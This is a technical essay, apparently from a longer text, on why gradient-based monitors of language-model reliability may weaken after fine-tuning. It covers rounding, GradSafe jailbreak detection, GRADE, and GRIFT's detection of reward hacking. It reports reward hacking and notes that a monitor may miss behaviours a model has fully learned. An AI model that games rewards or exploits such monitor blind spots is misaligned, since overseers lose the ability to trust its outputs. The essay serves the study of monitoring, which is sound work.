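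Image classifiers often reach this point. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) describe the common practice of continuing to train after a network classifies every training image correctly, which pushes the loss toward zero. They trained networks on seven image sets for 300 or 350 epochs. They counted the terminal phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet), because mislabeled and inconsistent images sometimes prevent a perfect fit.

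Text is much harder to fit exactly because a sentence that begins "The patient was given" can continue in many ways, and a good model has to spread its probability over them. The average next-token loss on fresh text can't fall below the text's conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next token given all the earlier ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that a model reaches this floor only with unlimited data and enough capacity. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the floor at about 0.59 bits per byte of text by extrapolating from the losses of public models. The best model in that comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.64. If the estimate is right, about 93% of that model's loss is irreducible.

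Individual gradients stay large even when the average loss is as low as it can go. Suppose the next token has three possible values with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model predicts exactly these probabilities. The residuals average to zero over the possible continuations, so the model has nothing left to learn. But the average residual size is 1.08, which equals the ExGrad score for these probabilities and is more than half the maximum. For this reason, Defazio does not expect near-zero gradients when a language model is trained on each text only once.

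A fine-tuning set, unlike fresh text, is finite. The phrase "The patient was given" may occur in it many times, but it probably follows any particular page of text only once, with one continuation. If a large model is trained on the text enough times, it can memorize that continuation and push its training loss below the floor.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much repetition this takes. They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The figures below are for one of these models, Olmo3-7B. Every run had 51,200 updates, so runs with more epochs used fewer examples. They recorded how often the model's top prediction on training text was the true token. When it was not, the true token had a probability of at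 most 0.5, so its residual size was at least 1. The last column is a lower limit derived from this.

| Epochs | Top prediction is the true token | Tokens with a residual size of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | at least 24.3% |
| 2 | 78.8% | at least 21.2% |
| 4 | 84.1% | at least 15.9% |
| 8 | 92.2% | at least 7.8% |
| 16 | 98.0% | at least 2.0% |
| 32 | 100.0% | none required |

After one to three epochs, roughly a fifth of the training tokens still have large gradients, so the claim that training makes gradients small on every training example is false. The claim is approximately true by 32 epochs, because the training loss is close to zero by then.

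Both situations occur in practice. Kopiczko and colleagues note that the developers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned for two epochs and those of DeepSeek-R1 for two or three, while the LIMO project used 15 epochs on a small, curated set. Developers have a reason to repeat their data, since Olmo3-7B's average accuracy on three difficult benchmarks rose from 17% after one epoch to 39% after 16. A team that trains for the best benchmark score may therefore stop when the model has memorized almost every training example.

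Early stopping can prevent this, but the result depends on the stopping rule. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. On held-out problems, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was lowest at epoch 2, but the model got the most final answers right at epoch 9. The learning rate also matters. With a very small one, the model still answered fewer than 70% of its own training problems correctly after ten epochs.

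Weight decay keeps a model's output scores from growing forever, but the limit it sets is extremely high, so it offers limited protection against shrinking gradients. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) tracks the margin, m = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct option. In a small network that learned modular arithmetic, weight decay stopped the margin from growing at about log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in Adam, the standard optimizer. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the margin levels off near 18.4, where the residual size is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Weight decay did keep the gradient from vanishing, but only after it had shrunk by a factor of tens of millions, and fine-tuning runs usually end long before that point.

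### Confidence on new questions

Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that all models that fit every training label exactly make the same predictions on the training inputs, however they work inside. Their predictions on new inputs can differ completely.

Two models can both have zero gradients on the training set and still have very different residuals on new questions. In one extreme case, a lookup table stores every training answer and gives all options equal probability on any other question. In another, a nearest-neighbor rule repeats the answer to the most similar training question with a probability of 1. If a monitor uses the model's own answer as its target, the residual on every new question is large for the lookup table and zero for the nearest-neighbor rule. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because every new question gets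 the same score.

Real networks fall somewhere in between. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies them by how their error rate on new inputs changes as the training set grows. Overfitting is benign if the error rate approaches the lowest any model could achieve, tempered if it settles above that level but below the rate for random guessing, and catastrophic if the model ends up no better than guessing.

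To tell these apart, they deliberately flipped some of the training labels. Networks trained until they fitted every label, including the flipped ones, showed tempered overfitting, meaning their error rate on correctly labeled new images rose roughly in line with the share of flipped labels. Networks whose training stopped early were close to benign. In one comparison, the same architecture was benign after one epoch on handwritten digits and tempered once it had fitted every label.

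Suppose a tenth of the hospital's training answers contain a wrong dose, scattered at random. A model with benign overfitting would ideally give the right dose a probability of about 0.9 on a new question, which leaves a residual size of 0.2. A model with tempered overfitting would get about a tenth of new questions wrong. It might also be nearly certain of those wrong doses, because it fitted every training answer with near certainty, and their gradients would then be tiny. This last step is a guess, because the taxonomy covers error rates, not confidence. The neural network experiments also used moderate-sized image sets and synthetic data, not language.

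There is some evidence that language models can become more confident during training while their predictions match held-out reference solutions less well. Kopiczko and colleagues held out 1,000 examples and found that, as the number of epochs increased, the loss on these examples rose while the entropy of the model's predictions fell. Ruan and colleagues found a similar rise in loss on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Between the second and tenth epochs, the perplexity of the held-out reference solutions rose from 4.5 to 40.5, which means the probability of a typical reference token fell from 0.22 to 0.025. Accuracy rose from 22% to 25% over the same epochs.

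On new questions, the gradient against the reference answer therefore appears to grow, because the model gives that answer less probability. Low entropy usually means a high top probability, so the gradient against the model's own top prediction probably shrinks. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this happens because a problem often has several valid solutions and a heavily trained model commits to one of them. A monitor without an answer key can compute only the gradient against the top prediction, which is the one that probably shrinks.

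This evidence is indirect, since neither team measured gradients on new questions. The entropy figures also come from predictions on reference solutions, and a model's confidence may behave differently when it writes its own answer.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that once a network gets every training example right, its updates mostly multiply all the output scores by a constant. This lowers the training loss without changing any prediction. It is also one way confidence could spread to new inputs, because the scaling usually comes from larger weights, which enlarge the scores on those inputs too. For example, if a model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, tripling its scores changes them to 0.93 and 0.07. The residual size against its own answer drops from 0.60 to 0.15, whether the answer is right or wrong. The experiments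 used small networks on tasks such as modular arithmetic and digit recognition, and most were trained without weight decay.

### Smaller scores can rank answers equally well

Dividing every score by the same number leaves the AUROC unchanged, but fine-tuning may not shrink all scores by the same factor. For example, suppose the model answers the same three of six new questions correctly before and after fine-tuning. The monitor scores each answer by the size of the residual computed against the model's own answer, 2(1 − p).

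| Answer | p before | Score before | p after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.990 | 0.020 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.030 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.960 | 0.080 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.950 | 0.100 |
| Wrong | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.988 | 0.024 |

Before fine-tuning, the monitor ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A threshold of 0.65 flags all three errors and raises one false alarm. After fine-tuning, every score is at least ten times smaller, but the order is the same, so the AUROC is still 8/9. The old threshold now flags none of the errors. Lowering it to 0.022 again flags all three, with one false alarm.

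Now suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of the last wrong answer to 0.999 instead of 0.988, perhaps because the model has memorized an error. The answer's score becomes 0.002, which is lower than the scores of all three right answers, so the AUROC falls to 6/9, or 0.67. Any threshold low enough to flag this error would also flag every other answer.

The fifth premise, that a smaller signal separates right answers from wrong ones less well, is therefore false as a general rule. Fine-tuning damages the ranking only if it raises the model's confidence in some wrong answers above its confidence in right ones. If it compresses the scores but keeps their order, a new threshold fixes the problem, and setting one takes only some new labeled questions.

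Even a uniform change to the model, such as multiplying all output scores by the same constant, can alter how its answers rank by confidence, but only when questions have more than two options. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on one question. On another, its top answer has 0.45 and eleven other options have 0.05 each. The model starts out slightly more confident in its first answer. Tripling the scores raises that answer only to 0.58, because it has a close rival, but raises the second to 0.99. Whether this reversal helps the monitor depends on which answer is right.

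An error of fixed size also matters more as scores shrink. An error of 0.01 can easily reverse the order of two scores of 0.024 and 0.020, though it could not have reversed 0.70 and 0.60. Differences in feature size don't matter more for small scores, because they affect large and small scores in proportion.

### When the computed gradient rounds to zero

Rounding produces errors of this kind. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that takes half the memory of the 32-bit format but keeps only two or three significant digits. Kopiczko and colleagues loaded their models in this format. Bfloat16 has only five values between 0.98 and 1, so rounding will give many answers the same probability even though their true probabilities differ.

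The way standard software computes the probability of the top option causes a worse problem. It uses a formula equivalent to 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding anything below about 0.004 to 1 gives exactly 1. When e^(−m) is that small, the computed probability is exactly 1, and both the loss and the answer's own entry in the residual are exactly zero. Barron and colleagues give the margin at which this happens in three formats, and the last column converts it into the probability left for all the other options.

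| Number format | Margin at which rounding gives zero | Probability left for other options |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The bfloat16 limit is easy to reach, since it corresponds to a probability of about 0.996. The wrong answer at 0.999 and any answer at 0.9999 are both past it, so a monitor that uses the loss as its score can't distinguish them.

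The entries for the other options survive because software computes them directly as small numbers, without adding them to 1. They stay above zero up to a margin of about 88. Once the answer's own entry rounds to zero, the computed residual is about half its true size. This happens only to the answers with the smallest scores, so it doesn't change their order. A monitor therefore loses its signal if its score is based on the loss or on the answer's own entry, but keeps some if the score is based on the whole gradient.

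Prieto and colleagues saw this kind of rounding while training a small network to do modular addition. The gradient for the correct option became exactly zero for a large share of the training examples. This happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and earlier with smaller training sets. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) describes a similar case. Heavily trained image networks seemed to resist attacks that follow the gradient until the attackers rescaled the output scores before computing the gradient.

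Rescaling works for an attacker, who needs only a usable direction for each image. It works less well for a monitor because it squeezes all very confident predictions into the same range, removing the differences the monitor is meant to rank. Barron and colleagues have a better remedy, which is to compute the answer's entry as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)). This is mathematically the same as p − 1 but keeps the small number in the numerator, where rounding doesn't erase it. With output scores of 9, −9 and −9, standard 32-bit code gives a loss of exactly zero, while the corrected code gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

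A monitor can use this formula without changing the model, because the margin is still present in the output scores. If the model produces those scores in bfloat16, rounding in the scores themselves can change the residual by several percent, because bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Better arithmetic recovers only the score that the model's confidence implies. For the wrong answer at 0.999, that score is 0.002, which still ranks below all three right answers.

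## Gradient direction as a signal, and how it changes during training

A gradient has a direction as well as a length. Two answers can produce equally short gradients that would change quite different parameters. Several monitors therefore use only the direction, or some other property that doesn't depend on scale. The fourth premise of the argument, that the monitor measures the gradient's size, is false for these monitors. They can still get worse after fine-tuning, but for other reasons.

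The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (‖g‖ ‖r‖)

Let g be the new gradient and r a reference direction. Their dot product, g · r, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

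### From unsafe prompts to wrong answers

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, used cosine similarity to detect jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse them. They computed each prompt's gradient on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using "Sure" as the fixed reply.

Their reference came from only four prompts, two unsafe and two safe. They cut every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices, and averaged each slice over the two unsafe prompts. They then kept the slices where the unsafe prompts' cosine similarity to this average exceeded the safe prompts' by more than 1, out of a possible 2. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns passed. A new prompt's score is its mean similarity to the unsafe average over these slices.

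On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, GradSafe had an AUPRC of 0.936. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and random guessing would score about 0.44 on this set. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples for this task, scored 0.889. On a second set, ToxicChat, selecting slices raised GradSafe's score to 0.755, from 0.633 when Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients.

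GradSafe's performance also depended on the model's training. On the pretrained version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, its AUPRC on XSTest was only 0.574. Xie and colleagues think that unsafe prompts have similar gradients because making the model reply "Sure" to any of them would mean undoing its safety training. If so, fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals could remove the signal even while the gradients stay large.

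Kamat and colleagues applied a similar method to wrong answers. They sorted questions by whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. For each group, they averaged the gradients against two fixed replies, "Sure" and "Unfortunately", using one weight matrix in each layer. To judge a new question, they computed its gradient in every layer, took the cosine similarity with each group's averages, and passed the similarities to a small trained classifier.

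Grad Detect was tested on eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. Its AUROC for telling correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. On TriviaQA it was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's confidence and 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. Neither baseline learns from labeled answers, so a classifier trained on the last layer's hidden states is a fairer comparison. That classifier scored 0.09 to 0.14 lower than Grad Detect on the same model.

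The first five layers alone reached 96% to 97% of the full accuracy, so the signal isn't confined to the final layers and is unlikely to come only from the last layer's features and residual.

Because Grad Detect uses fixed replies, its gradient depends on the question and the model but not on the answer the model gives. If the hospital's model answers the same question "5 mg" once and "10 mg" another time, both answers get the same score. Grad Detect can estimate whether a model is likely to get a question right, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The experiments avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token, so each question had only one answer.

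### The shape of a gradient

GRADE, a monitor by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, needs no reference direction. It measures how many different directions a gradient spreads over. For one weight matrix in a layer, the gradient is

g = Σ δₜhₜᵀ

where hₜ is the hidden state that enters the matrix at token t, and δₜ describes how the loss would change if the matrix's output at that token changed. Each row of g is therefore a weighted sum of hidden states. The hidden states represent the knowledge that the question has activated, so Wang, Liang and colleagues reasoned that the part of this space the gradient occupies should indicate how much of that knowledge needs updating.

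To measure it, they express the gradient in terms of the hidden states and compute its stable rank. Any matrix has a list of singular values, which are its strengths along independent directions. In one version of the monitor, the stable rank is the sum of these strengths divided by the largest. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.75. Dividing all three by a million doesn't change the result, so a uniformly smaller gradient has the same score. An ordinary rank, which counts the strengths above a fixed cutoff, would fall as the gradient shrank.

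GRADE divides the gradient's stable rank by that of the hidden states, mainly to reduce the effect of input length. In one test, this lowered the correlation with length from 0.36 to 0.18. A small classifier then takes the ratios from all layers as input. It is trained on questions labeled by whether the model can answer them.

The monitor comes in two versions. One computes its gradient from the entropy of the next-token prediction, before the model answers. The other uses the model's own answer as the target. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six question sets, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 and the second's from 0.76 to 0.96.

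These figures probably overstate how well GRADE would work in practice. Wang, Liang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and, on most sets, kept only questions that the model got right at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. This removed 8% to 23% of the questions, the ones whose outcomes were hardest to predict.

Another of their tests, closer to the worry about fine-tuning, used 500 questions to which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. GRADE flagged 72.6% of them, a classifier trained on hidden states flagged 67.5%, and an entropy score flagged 32.8%. This suggests that the shape of a gradient can reveal some confident errors that the output probabilities miss. But all 500 answers were wrong, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test would need an equal number of confident right answers to measure false alarms.

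The results from Kamat and colleagues and from Wang, Liang and colleagues show that direction and shape can help find errors in general-purpose models. Neither group repeated its tests after fine-tuning a model on a domain, so the results don't show whether these signals still help after specialization.

### What normalizing can't restore

Cosine similarity divides each gradient by its length, so shrinking the gradient doesn't change the result. If g is (3, 4) and the reference is (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6. If fine-tuning shrinks g to (0.003, 0.004), the similarity is still 0.6.

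However, small gradients are more sensitive to errors of a fixed size, because normalizing enlarges the error along with the signal. Adding an error of (0.004, −0.001) to the original gradient leaves the similarity at 0.60, but adding it to the smaller gradient raises the similarity to 0.92.

Many numerical errors are harmless here because they are proportional to the gradient and shrink with it, but rounding probabilities near 1 is dangerous. If an answer has a probability of 0.998 and two alternatives have 0.0015 and 0.0005, the true residual is (−0.002, 0.0015, 0.0005). In bfloat16, the first entry can round to zero, and the computed residual then has a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the true one. If 100 alternatives shared the remaining probability equally, the similarity would be 0.10. Rounding that a monitor based on length can tolerate may therefore turn the residual almost at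 right angles to its true direction. Barron and colleagues' formula avoids the problem, as does using a fixed reply to which the model assigns a low probability.

Fine-tuning can also change a gradient's direction by shrinking some parts of the gradient more than others. An answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so if nine of ten tokens become almost certain, the tenth determines most of the direction. This makes the direction a better signal of reliability if the tenth token is the number in a drug dose, but not if it is only the choice between beginning with "Give" or "The".

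If a monitor uses a reference direction, fine-tuning can also make that direction outdated. The reference is an average of gradients computed with the old parameters, and fine-tuning changes both the residuals and the sensitivities that produced those gradients. The reference can then stop matching the gradients that the same kind of example produces in the new model.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) helps explain how this could happen. It analyzes how one model can pick up a trait from another by training on outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. With more examples, the average gradient approaches FΔ, where Δ is the trait's true direction and F is the Fisher information. F gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the model's predictions. Averaging removes random noise from the gradient but not this weighting.

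F depends on the model's current predictions, so fine-tuning can change it. Suppose a trait lies equally along two directions, Δ = (1, 1). Before fine-tuning, F weights them by 1 and 0.1, so the average gradient is (1, 0.1). Fine-tuning makes the model very confident about the outputs that the first direction affects, so that direction's weight falls to 0.01. The average gradient is now (0.01, 0.1), and its cosine similarity with the old reference is 0.20, even though Δ has not changed.

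Adding more reference examples reduces noise but would not fix this. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of unsafe reference prompts from two to ten, the mean AUPRC on XSTest rose from 0.911 to 0.932. The choice of examples also matters, since Kamat and colleagues lost six percentage points of accuracy when they built their references only from examples the model was uncertain about.

It is unknown how quickly gradient references become outdated in practice. The closest evidence concerns directions in a model's activations (its internal states). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for personality traits early in pretraining and found that they could still steer those traits in the post-trained model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cautions that a model may represent a trait in a different direction at a later checkpoint.

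The first result is encouraging, but a gradient also depends on the residual, which can change even if the activation direction does not. A team can recompute its reference directions on the fine-tuned model instead of relying on the old ones, but this requires labeled examples.

### Clustering gradients during reinforcement learning

In RLVR, the program that assigns rewards often checks only the final answer. A model can therefore earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it, which is called reward hacking, and still write reasoning that looks sound. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, built GRIFT to detect this from the direction of gradients at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It works in four steps:

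1. Pick the five layers whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before, and attach small LoRA matrices to them.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for those matrices, with the model's own reasoning and answer as the target.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving angles, and divide the result by its length.
4. Sort the results into two clusters and have a strong language model inspect the 16 examples nearest the center of each. The cluster with fewer honest solutions becomes the hacking cluster.

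Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on math, code and logic problems. The math and code prompts contained hidden hints. In math, for example, the correct answer was disguised as a problem ID. They labeled an answer as hacked if the model was right with the true hint but wrong with a false one. The logic problems were multiple-choice questions from AR-LSAT, which a model can get right by guessing, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was valid.

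F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. GRIFT's F1 was about 80% on logic and code. TRACE, which cuts the model's reasoning short at several points to see how early the model can give a rewarded answer, reached about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning reached 40% on logic and 10% on code.

GRIFT's lead on math was largest early in training, before hacking was obvious in the text. Its F1 was 77% at step 5, while TRACE reached at most 53% in the early steps and the language model at most 43%. But GRIFT used labels for 32 inspected examples per checkpoint, and the other two methods used none.

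GRIFT's F1 on math collapsed by step 20. The table compares it with two versions that cluster other information about the same answers.

| Training step | GRIFT | Clusters of text embeddings | Clusters of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute this collapse to class imbalance. By step 20, the model hacked 92% of its answers, and the clustering method tends to form groups of more similar size. The table supports their explanation over a gradient signal that vanished with training, because the other two versions use no gradients and collapsed at the same point.

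F1 can also fall because one class becomes rare. Suppose a detector recognizes 80% of honest solutions and mistakes 20% of hacked ones for honest. If both kinds are equally common, its F1 for honest solutions is 80%. If only 8% of solutions are honest, its F1 is 39%, although it separates the two kinds as well as before.

The lengths of the gradients show no sign of vanishing either. On math, the mean length rose from 0.23 to 0.27 for hacked answers between steps 5 and 10, and fell from 0.24 to 0.22 for honest ones. These measurements stop before the collapse, so the gradients may still have shrunk by step 20. Lengths within each group varied by about 0.1, so length alone could hardly have separated the two groups, and GRIFT's success at these steps must have come from direction.

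The code experiment ran longer, and hacking was less dominant, at 81% of answers by step 300. In the cluster labeled honest, 59% of answers were honest at step 75 and 57% at step 375, according to the test with false hints. In the hacking cluster, the figures were 10% and 9%. The directions were therefore about as informative after 300 more steps of training.

F1 on logic fell from 83% at step 5 to 77% at step 25. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the drop to a third group of gradients that appeared late in training and that a method limited to two clusters can't represent.

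GRIFT fits and labels new clusters at every checkpoint, so it never depends on an outdated reference. Its results are the best evidence that gradient direction can remain useful while a model trains, if the monitor is updated along with the model. They don't show whether direction would remain useful if gradients were much smaller or if clusters were reused from an earlier checkpoint.

### A trait can fade from the gradient as the model learns it

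GRIFT detects shortcuts that a model is still learning, but gradients may reveal much less about a behavior the model has already learned. *The gradient-content probe* (August 2026), an experiment posted on a project wiki, tested how much a single gradient reveals about a training text.

The experiment used math answers written in two styles, sycophantic (flattering the user) and neutral. With the model's parameters frozen, the average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.090 higher for texts in the same style than for texts in different styles. The gradients therefore contained information about style as well as about the math.

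In a second run, the model updated its parameters after every text. The table divides this run into quarters. The third column shows the same measurement after subtracting each quarter's average gradient, and the last column shows the difference in loss between the two styles.

| Quarter of training | Trait's mark | After subtracting the average gradient | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0150 | 0.0153 | 0.59 |
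| Second | 0.0061 | 0.0060 | 0.46 |
| Third | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.38 |

The trait's mark fell by 97%. *The gradient-content probe* concludes that the mark fades because the model has learned the trait. Parameter drift could also have weakened the mark, by giving all the gradients a shared component that hid the difference between styles. Subtracting the average gradient would remove such a component, but it made almost no difference.

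This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one run with one random seed, and the project never ran the second seed it had planned. The project also treated differences below roughly 0.01 as noise in its frozen measurements, and only the first quarter's figure is clearly above that level. Learning may be part of the explanation, but the difference in loss narrowed by only about a third, so one style was still harder for the model to predict when the mark had almost disappeared.

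Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of the same effect in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers with an "evil" persona, such as advice on how to manipulate people. They computed a direction for the trait by running the original model on evil and non-evil answers and subtracting the average non-evil activations from the average evil ones. During fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. A positive value means that the training signal points toward more of the trait.

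The similarity fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 while the trait score rose to about 92 out of 100, so the positive signal disappeared as the model acquired the trait. Both values are small, as is common for cosine similarities in spaces with thousands of dimensions, but the gradient component they measure mattered. When Grant and colleagues forced that component to point away from the trait throughout one epoch of training, the trait score was 0.5 instead of 90.

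However, deleting the component left the score at 89.6, so the model could also learn the trait through other directions. If a signal disappears along one direction, the rest of the gradient may still carry information about the trait.

An outdated trait direction is unlikely to explain this result. After training, the model's activations extended 5.7 units further along the original direction than before. The direction still detected the trait in the activations, even though the gradient no longer had a positive component along it.

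Grant and colleagues repeated the starting measurement for six traits and on four models. It was positive in every setting except sycophancy, where it was −0.0013. They tracked its change during training in depth for only one trait and one model. They also used gradients with respect to activations, whereas most reliability monitors use gradients with respect to parameters.

An experiment with many more runs found a signal that weakened but did not disappear. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, trained small image networks with 100 random seeds. A teacher network learned to recognize handwritten digits. A student with the same initial parameters then learned, from images of random noise, to copy three extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student still learned to recognize digits, with an average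 accuracy of 55%.

At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for copying the extra outputs with the gradient for recognizing digits, both computed at the student's current parameters. The two gradients were most aligned early in training, when the student was learning digits fastest. Their cosine similarity was positive on 78% of all steps and averaged 0.0075. Removing the aligned part of the copying gradient reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance for ten digits.

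This agrees with the idea that a gradient shows what a model is currently learning. It doesn't test what happens when learning is complete, because students with 55% accuracy still had much to learn about digits.

### Watching a behavior develop and auditing it afterwards

A team that controls the training can check the gradients of its training examples for signs of an unwanted behavior. These gradients are informative at that stage because the model doesn't yet fit the examples. An auditor who computes gradients on the finished model with the same examples may find almost nothing, because the model now fits them. A weak signal in an audit could therefore mean that the model never learned the behavior or that it learned it thoroughly.

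*The gradient-content probe* draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports: that gradients can be used for monitoring during training but not for forensics afterwards. It tested only gradients computed on the training texts, and an auditor can choose other texts. For example, if a model has learned to give evil answers, harmless answers to the same questions should now have a low probability and produce large gradients. An auditor could also examine activations, where Grant and colleagues found that the learned trait was easy to see after training.

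A reliability monitor on a fine-tuned model has access to the model only after training. If a hospital's model has thoroughly learned a wrong dose, the gradient of the loss with the model's own answer as the target no longer points toward learning that dose.

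## What flat minima imply for gradient signals

A flat minimum is a trained solution around which the loss changes little when the parameters move slightly. Researchers have long linked such minima to good performance on new data. Flatness implies that the gradient averaged over the training distribution is small, but it implies much less about the gradient on a single new question. It therefore gives only limited support to the claim that fine-tuning makes gradient-based reliability signals vanish.

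### Curvature as an average squared gradient

The usual measure of flatness is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entries say how fast each part of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so a small move δ changes the loss by

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along it. A step of 0.1 along an eigenvector raises the loss by 0.5 if the eigenvalue is 100, but by only 0.005 if it is 1. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) describes two common ways to reduce the Hessian to one number, which are to take its largest eigenvalue or its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

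The link to gradients comes from splitting the Hessian in two. For one training example,

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ rₖ∇²zₖ

Here J is the table of sensitivities, zₖ is the output score of option k, rₖ is that option's entry in the residual, and S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output scores. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the first term equals the Fisher information. The second term shrinks with the residuals and vanishes if the model fits the data perfectly. Language models rarely fit that well, but the second term also averages to zero when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, because the residuals for each input then average to zero.

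The Fisher information is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer drawn from the model's own predictions. The trace of ggᵀ is the squared length of g, so

trace(F) = average of ‖g‖²

For a well-fitted model, a smaller Hessian trace therefore means smaller gradients of this kind on the training distribution.

At the last layer, the second term is always zero because the output scores are linear in the weights, so the trace is the squared length of the features times 1 − Σpₖ². When fine-tuning moves three options from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, this last factor falls 14-fold, from 0.54 to 0.039. The squared length of the residual against the model's own top answer falls 400-fold, from 0.26 to 0.00065. The first factor falls more slowly because it averages the squared residual over all three options, weighted by their probabilities.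 Over 98% of the remaining 0.039 comes from the two options that the model almost never picks, whose gradients are still large.

A flat loss at an input limits the gradient there. The top answer contributes p‖g‖² to the trace, so if its probability p is at least 0.5, its squared gradient norm ‖g‖² is at most twice the trace.

But the last-layer curvature does not depend on which answer is correct. In the example, it is 0.039 times the squared feature length whether the model's top answer is right or wrong. Gradients against the training labels would instead give the "empirical Fisher", which Kunstner and colleagues warn against using as a measure of curvature.

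### Other inputs and rescaled parameters

A flat minimum is flat on average over the training data, but the loss on other inputs can curve steeply at the same parameters. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this on trained image classifiers. The table gives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on images like those in the training set, on unfamiliar images that are similar to them or hard to tell apart from them, and on images that differ more.

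| Training set | Familiar | Unfamiliar, closer | Unfamiliar, further |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet, 200 categories | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The traces of individual images followed the same pattern. That pattern is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a new drug-dose question is familiar to the hospital's model whether or not it answers correctly.

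Park and colleagues used this pattern to build a detector, FOLD. It measures curvature with respect to the last layer's features instead of the parameters, so it needs only a forward pass. Its signal also shrinks, because longer feature vectors make the output probabilities more extreme and the curvature then goes to zero. To correct for this, they divide the features by a power of their length. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, dividing by the full length raised FOLD's AUROC from 0.897 to 0.925.

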